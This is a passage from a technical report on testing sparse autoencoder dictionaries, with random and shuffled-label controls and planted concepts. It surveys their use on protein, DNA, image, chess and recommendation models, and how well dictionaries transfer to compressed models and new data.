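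An analyst with an open reader model can therefore try its neurons as a ready-made dictionary. This isn't possible with embeddings from a commercial service, which returns only the final vector. The late-2026 studies mainly concern how models work, so it remains to be tested whether neurons would also produce better lists of hypotheses about a dataset.

### Which claims survive

These results don't undermine a presence claim that has been checked against the texts. If a latent suggests that chatbot A uses more emojis and a count confirms it, the finding would hold even if the latent came from a random dictionary. The same is true of a prediction claim if a judge marks the concept in new pairs and the marks predict the raters' choices. The random controls do cast doubt on the credit given to the dictionary, since a simpler method might have led to the same hypothesis.

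Results that use activations directly, such as a count of documents that activate a "sarcasm" latent, are more open to doubt, because partly random dictionaries can also get good label scores and carry predictive information.

A latent's readable label can't support a claim that the model relies on the labelled concept, because latents can be readable even when their directions are nearly random or the network has learned nothing. Interventions are much better evidence, but they need controls too, because changing a latent changes everything its direction overlaps with. A successful edit shows that the model uses something along that direction, which may not be the concept in the label.

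### A test protocol

Four tests cover most of these problems. The example used here is a search for concepts that predict raters' choices, but the same tests can be used to compare datasets with little change.

1. **Random dictionary.** Train a frozen-encoder control on the same data with the same settings, then put it through every later step, including labelling and judging. If the trained dictionary yields 15 confirmed hypotheses and the control yields 12, training has added little. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running all three controls with several seeds and comparing them on each measure separately. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, but the small dictionaries used with embeddings take minutes.

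2. **Shuffled labels.** Reassign the raters' choices to the pairs at random and repeat the search several times, including the selection of latents. With 1,000 pairs, the strongest of 32 independent, irrelevant latents will have a correlation of about 0.07 with the choices by chance. For 65,536 latents, the figure is about 0.14. To compare datasets, shuffle the texts between them. If several texts come from one author, move them together, or the chance level will look lower than it is.

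3. **Planted concept.** Add texts with a known concept at several rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and give the results to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The lowest rate at which they notice the concept shows how much a negative result is worth. If they miss it at 1%, the analyst can't claim that the data contain no other pattern that rare.

4. **Simple text baseline.** Try length, word counts and a language model that reads a sample and proposes hypotheses. Give each method the same number of hypotheses and the same judge. The reader model's neurons are another useful baseline where they are available. If word counts predict the choices as well as the latents do, they are the better tool for prediction, though the latents may still suggest concepts that the counts don't.

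To support a claim that a model relies on a feature, an intervention on the feature's latent must also be compared with the same intervention on random latents of similar strength. Suppose that setting the emoji latent to zero lowers a reward model's score by 0.5, while zeroing comparable random latents lowers it by 0.4 on average. Most of the drop may then come from disturbing the model, and only the remaining 0.1 would be a reason to suspect that the model relies on emojis.

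## Using the method on proteins, images, games and recommendations

A sparse autoencoder takes only vectors as input, so developers can train one on vectors from a model of proteins, photographs or purchases without changing its equations. For each kind of data, though, an analyst has to know what each vector describes, name latents without being able to read the inputs as text, and find something to check the names against.

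| Model | What one vector describes | Where names can come from | What to check them against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | One amino acid in its chain | Database entries, sometimes summarised by a language model | Biologists' annotations, laboratory tests |
| Genomes | One letter of DNA in its sequence | Annotated genomes | Annotations of other genomes, laboratory tests |
| Images | One patch, or the whole image | People looking at examples, or a model that links images to words | Outlined objects, expert knowledge |
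| Board games | A square or a position | Facts computed from the board | The rules of the game |
| Recommendations | One user's history | Titles, genres and tags of the items | Tags, and what users choose next |

The unit can vary within a field. For example, *PairSAE* (2026) uses vectors that describe pairs of positions in a protein, so a latent can represent a relationship between two positions.

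### Proteins

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 latents for each of the model's six layers, whose vectors have 320 entries.

Simon and Zou compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records where known structures and functional sites occur in proteins. The usual F1 score underrates latents that are active on only a small part of a domain. For example, one latent is active on two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.011, which would make its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculate precision per amino acid but recall per domain, and count a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it. This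 raises the latent's recall and F1 to 1.

By this measure, up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 entries of the original vector. The latents covered up to 143 concepts, and the entries covered up to 15.

The difference is smaller as a share, because the dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the vector has entries. Matches make up 25% of the latents and 14% of the entries. The test also counts an entry as active only when its value is high, so it would miss one that marks a concept with strongly negative values. The number of concepts covered is better evidence for the dictionary, although having more units also gives it more chances of a match.

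Simon and Zou then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the whole process. Hundreds of the new latents tracked single types of amino acid, but none matched a more complex Swiss-Prot concept. For proteins, then, a dictionary can pick up simple properties of the input from a scrambled network, but it needs a trained one to find binding sites and domains. The tests on text had left open whether finding complex features requires a trained network.

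Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the latents matched any annotation. To name more of them, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet database information about proteins that activated a latent to different degrees. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict how strongly new proteins would activate it. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. But Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so a description could score well by identifying the right family of proteins even if it was wrong about which amino acids matter.

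Some of the latents' apparent errors were missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. One latent is active on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in some enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in the remaining protein. Another latent led to a missing annotation for a type of domain called peptidase S1. Both finds are useful, but InterPro already had these annotations. A third latent's activations suggested binding sites in proteins that have no such annotation, but nobody had yet tested whether those sites exist.

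The researchers also tested whether the model relies on some of its latents. In collagen, every third amino acid is usually glycine. They took three latents that are active on this pattern and raised their activations on a single glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position three places later. Raising latents that respond to any glycine affected only the position where they were raised. This comparison strengthens the result because it shows that the effect depends on which glycine latents are changed.

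The model in this study has only 8 million parameters. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* extends the method to a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, which underlies a protein structure prediction program. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained dictionaries on ESM-2 and released InterProt, a tool that displays latents on protein sequences and structures. They present latents as a source of hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

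Such hypotheses are easier to test when they concern a property that a laboratory can measure. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* fine-tunes a protein model to predict how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's embeddings. Some latents associated with heat resistance mark known stabilising features, such as disulfide bonds. Others mark amino acids that nobody had previously identified as stabilising. These are still candidates, which a laboratory could test by replacing the amino acid and checking whether the nanobody becomes less stable.

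### Genomes

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that even experts struggle to read DNA directly. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained the DNA model Evo 2 on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Goodfire trained a BatchTopK dictionary on layer 26 of the model, using genomes from bacteria and more complex organisms.

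The researchers started with a known concept, such as a gene for a type of RNA, and searched for latents that are more active on DNA containing it, rather than starting with a latent and looking for what its examples share. Starting from the concept avoids having to interpret raw DNA, but it can only label latents with concepts that biologists have already annotated.

One latent found in this way is active on prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome, and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a defence. It stayed active when the researchers replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA. They concluded that the model associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorised viral sequences. The result also means that "prophage" is an imprecise label, since the latent can be active where there is no viral DNA.

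*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the same latent on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the latent clearly marked the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2. The latent did well given that nobody had trained it to find prophages. But prophages are a known concept with labelled examples, so the classifier is the better choice, as classifiers usually were for text.

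*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* makes a broader comparison, using annotations of the human genome. Evo 2's latents were more interpretable than its raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations, a clear advantage but a smaller one than the protein counts might suggest.

Other researchers have searched the Evo 2 dictionary for latents that could help identify genomes of biosecurity interest (*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, 2026). They selected and displayed the latents on the same dataset, so they call the results candidate associations that still need testing on other genomes.

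### Images

Naming is easier when a model already connects images with words. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. For each latent, they took the direction it adds to the reconstruction and compared it with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words. The closest word became the latent's name:

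name of latent i = the word w with the highest cos(dᵢ, embedding of w)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction. If its cosine similarity is 0.3 with "fence", 0.2 with "gate" and 0.1 with "dog", the method names the latent "fence". It needs no example images and no language model to write labels.

Rao and colleagues then used the named latents to classify images. In one example, the latents for "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" were strongly active on a picture, and the classifier identified it as a ball pit. They could reuse the same dictionary for several sets of images, training only a new linear classifier for each.

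Every latent gets a name this way, including latents with no clear meaning. In a study with human raters, the images that activated a latent were less consistent when its direction was a poor match for its name. An analyst can therefore treat low similarity between the direction and the name as a warning that the latent may have no clear meaning, though it might also mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word or that no single word fits. The raters still found the latents easier to interpret than CLIP's neurons.

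Scientists often want to find features that have no common name. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method could find such features by checking whether it rediscovered ones people already knew. They used DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without captions, and divided each image into 256 patches with one vector each.

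For the first test, they trained dictionaries on general photographs, then applied them to ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined objects such as toilets and people. For each type of object, they used the outlines to find the best-matching latent, and they counted the type as recovered if that latent had an average precision of at least 0.3. They did the same with three older methods: k-means, which sorts vectors into clusters; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which vectors vary most; and SemiNMF, which builds vectors from non-negative amounts of learned directions.

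| Method | Active units per patch | Mean average precision | Types of object recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder with TopK | 64 | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The sparse autoencoders' advantage doesn't depend on using more active units. The standard version had more than any of the older methods, which could explain some of its lead, but the Matryoshka version did even better with only 64.

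The results depended heavily on the vision model. With Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text, a Matryoshka dictionary recovered only 9.2% of the object types, although it reconstructed the vectors better than the DINOv3 dictionary. An analyst who finds few readable latents should therefore try another vision model before giving up on the method.

The researchers next trained a dictionary on about 56,000 images of fish and tested it on other images in which the body parts were outlined. It recovered seven of the ten parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin. Parts that took up few image patches were harder to recover, which is a drawback for discovery because an undiscovered trait may well be small or rare.

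In both tests, the researchers needed outlines to find the right latent, and nobody has outlines of an unknown trait. Their third test is closer to real research. It uses *Heliconius* butterflies, some of which have evolved to look almost identical to other species. For three pairs of lookalike subspecies, the researchers ranked latents by how well they separated the two, using only the subspecies labels. They took each latent's highest activation in each image and calculated

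selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

Suppose a latent's activations are 5, 4 and 2 on three images of one subspecies and 3, 1 and 0 on three of the other. Pairing each image from the first group with each from the second gives nine pairs. The image from the first group has the higher activation in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89, and the selectivity is 0.78. A latent that does no better than guessing would have a selectivity of 0.

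A butterfly expert among the authors examined the five highest-ranked latents for each pair. The top one always matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. Between three and five of the top five matched known traits. Using the ranking, the researchers also found a photograph labelled as the wrong species.

This is good evidence that the method can give an expert a short and relevant list. It hasn't yet revealed a new trait, and Beattie and colleagues describe their work as preparation for that. A new trait might appear among the unmatched latents, but these could also reflect differences in how people photographed the specimens. The butterfly test also doesn't compare the ranking with another method's, so it's unclear how much the sparse autoencoder adds to an expert's search.

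### Board games

In games, unlike in biology or photography, we have complete knowledge of many concepts. A short program can determine whether a rook attacks a queen in any chess position, so an analyst can calculate a latent's precision and recall for that concept without relying on incomplete annotations or an LLM judge. Simon and Zou note that earlier researchers used chess and Othello this way, matching latents to labelled game states.

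A program can list the pieces under attack in a chess position, but not the plans behind a move. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for such plans in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program that is stronger than any human player and uses a neural network to decide which moves to explore. Starting from one position, Poupart compared later positions along the program's preferred line of play with those along a worse line.

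The dictionary has two groups of latents, one for what the lines share and one for what distinguishes them. Training adds a penalty if a shared latent has different activations on the two lines, or if a distinguishing latent is active on both. For a distinguishing latent, the penalty is the product of its two activations. Activations of 2 on the good line and 3 on the bad one give a penalty of 6, while activations of 2 and 0 give no penalty.

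The distinguishing latents barely separated good lines from bad ones. A linear classifier using them had an F1 of 0.566, compared with 0.537 for the shared latents. Guessing would give about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common. Of the distinguishing latents, 119 were active on more than 10% of the data, which also suggests that many were not specific to particular plans.

Poupart shows one latent that seems to track the safety of pieces and another that seems to track threats by a rook, but acknowledges choosing these examples by hand. Both concepts can be defined precisely enough for a program to check, so counting how often the latents match them over thousands of positions would be a better test. Without such a test, the study is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal a chess program's plans.

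### Recommendations

Many recommendation systems learn only from which users chose which items. They represent a film as an identification number and a user as a list of those numbers. If a latent tracks love stories, researchers can label it only by using information the system never received.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on three types of recommendation model and four public datasets. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the vector that represents a user's interests just before the model chooses items. To name a latent, they looked at the items in the histories of users who activated it and the items the model recommended to those users. One naming approach picked out characteristic words from the item descriptions, and another had a small Llama 3 model write a summary.

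The researchers tested the names by using them to predict activations on new cases. Human experts also rated the names' relevance at an average of 3.89 out of 4. These ratings show that the names suited the evidence the experts considered, but such ratings can be misleading, as they were in the Diplomacy study.

In this design, the recommendation model runs as usual and the sparse autoencoder only describes it. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) instead put the sparse autoencoder inside the model, so that users or editors could change the recommendations. Their models compress a user's history into a vector, then use this vector to score every item. The sparse autoencoder sits between the two steps. The researchers matched its latents to information about the items, such as genre or director, that they hadn't used in training.

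In ELSA, one of the two models they used, a new item's score is the dot product of its vector and the user's, so the effect of a latent is easy to calculate. Suppose a user raises the "love story" latent by 2. The system adds twice the latent's direction to the user's vector. A film whose vector has a dot product of 0.5 with that direction rises in score by 1, while a film with a dot product of −0.1 falls by 0.2. The rest of the user's vector stays the same, so the list should still reflect their other tastes.

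When the dictionary is inside the model, any information it loses is also unavailable for making recommendations. Spišák and colleagues report that a dictionary can preserve accuracy, but that how well it does so depends on the model and the training loss. They therefore consider the 2024 study too optimistic about adding sparse autoencoders to any recommendation model.

As with SARM, changing a latent is bound to change the scores, so a useful test must check whether the new recommendations fit the latent's name, preferably on items that were not used to name it. Even if they fit, the name may not explain why people watch the films, because tags only describe the films themselves. A latent labelled "David Lynch" might track viewers who like strange films in general. This may not matter to an editor who wants to promote Lynch's films, but the label would explain a viewer's taste poorly.

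### Three ways to generalise

Most of these projects trained a new dictionary for each model. They show that the training recipe works on many kinds of data, which is one way sparse autoencoders generalise. This doesn't show whether a finished dictionary can still reconstruct activations when the data or the model changes. Even if it can, a latent's label may no longer be right, as with the "living room" latent that did poorly on French translations.

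The three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. The method's success with proteins is no reason to expect that a dictionary trained on chat will suit medical records. If the dictionary reconstructed the medical records well, that would be a reason to keep using it, but the analyst would still have to test its labels on those records.

### Reusing a dictionary on a compressed model

Developers often compress a language model to make it cheaper to run. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether a dictionary trained on the original model still works on the compressed one. They removed half the weights in the main components of Gemma 2 2B with WANDA, a method that ranks each weight by its size times the strength of its input. A weight of 0.1 with an input of strength 50 scores 5, so it outranks a weight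 of 1 with an input of strength 2, which scores 2.

They then compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the compressed model. They did this at three places in layer 12: the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens; the output of the MLP step, which contains the neurons; and the residual stream, the running total to which both steps add. These are the results for explained variance:

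| Place in the model | Original dictionary | New dictionary | Drop from reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.859 | 0.057 |
| MLP output | 0.631 | 0.750 | 0.119 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.883 | 0.016 |

The drop is small for the residual stream, where most of the dictionaries in this report come from. For the MLP output, the original dictionary leaves 37% of the variance unexplained, compared with 25% for the new one. This comparison may not be exact, because the paper gives the compressed model's prediction loss without any dictionary as 5.056 in one column and 3.125 in the others, although all the columns should describe the same model.

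In a test of changing one fact about a city or a Nobel prize winner without changing others, the original dictionary still did better than the new one on all six kinds of fact for the MLP output. For the residual stream, the new dictionary did better on cities and the original on prize winners. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary, which seems reasonable for the residual stream. But they tested only one kind of compression on two fairly small models, and didn't check whether individual latents kept their meanings.

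### When an explanation meets new data

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested explanations more directly. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether the model has enough information to answer a question. Information can be missing in very different ways. A passage may omit the answer, an equation may include an undefined variable, or a question may ask for the age of someone the model has no information about.

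The researchers chose latents using 2,000 questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were correct about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier trained on the raw activations. They then tested the latents and the classifier on four other datasets without retraining.

Several latents and the linear classifier did well on equations. A few latents matched the classifier on another set of questions about passages, but latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The classifier did badly on questions about celebrities, where some latents did considerably better. Rewording the instructions made little difference to either method, so the poor results came from the change in the kind of question.

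The researchers found better latents when they chose them separately for each dataset. Every dataset had a latent that was right more than 80% of the time, but it was often not one of the latents chosen using SQuAD. The label "unanswerable question" would have been too broad for the best SQuAD latent.

Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may be part of the cause. If the dictionary has one latent for missing passages and another for unknown people, SQuAD has no examples that would lead a search to the second, so adding more latents that suit SQuAD can't fix this.

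Searching with examples from several sources might help, because a latent that works on passages, equations and celebrities is more likely to track the general concept. The analyst should still reserve at least one source for the final test. If no single latent passes, giving each one a narrow label, such as "the passage doesn't contain the answer", is safer.
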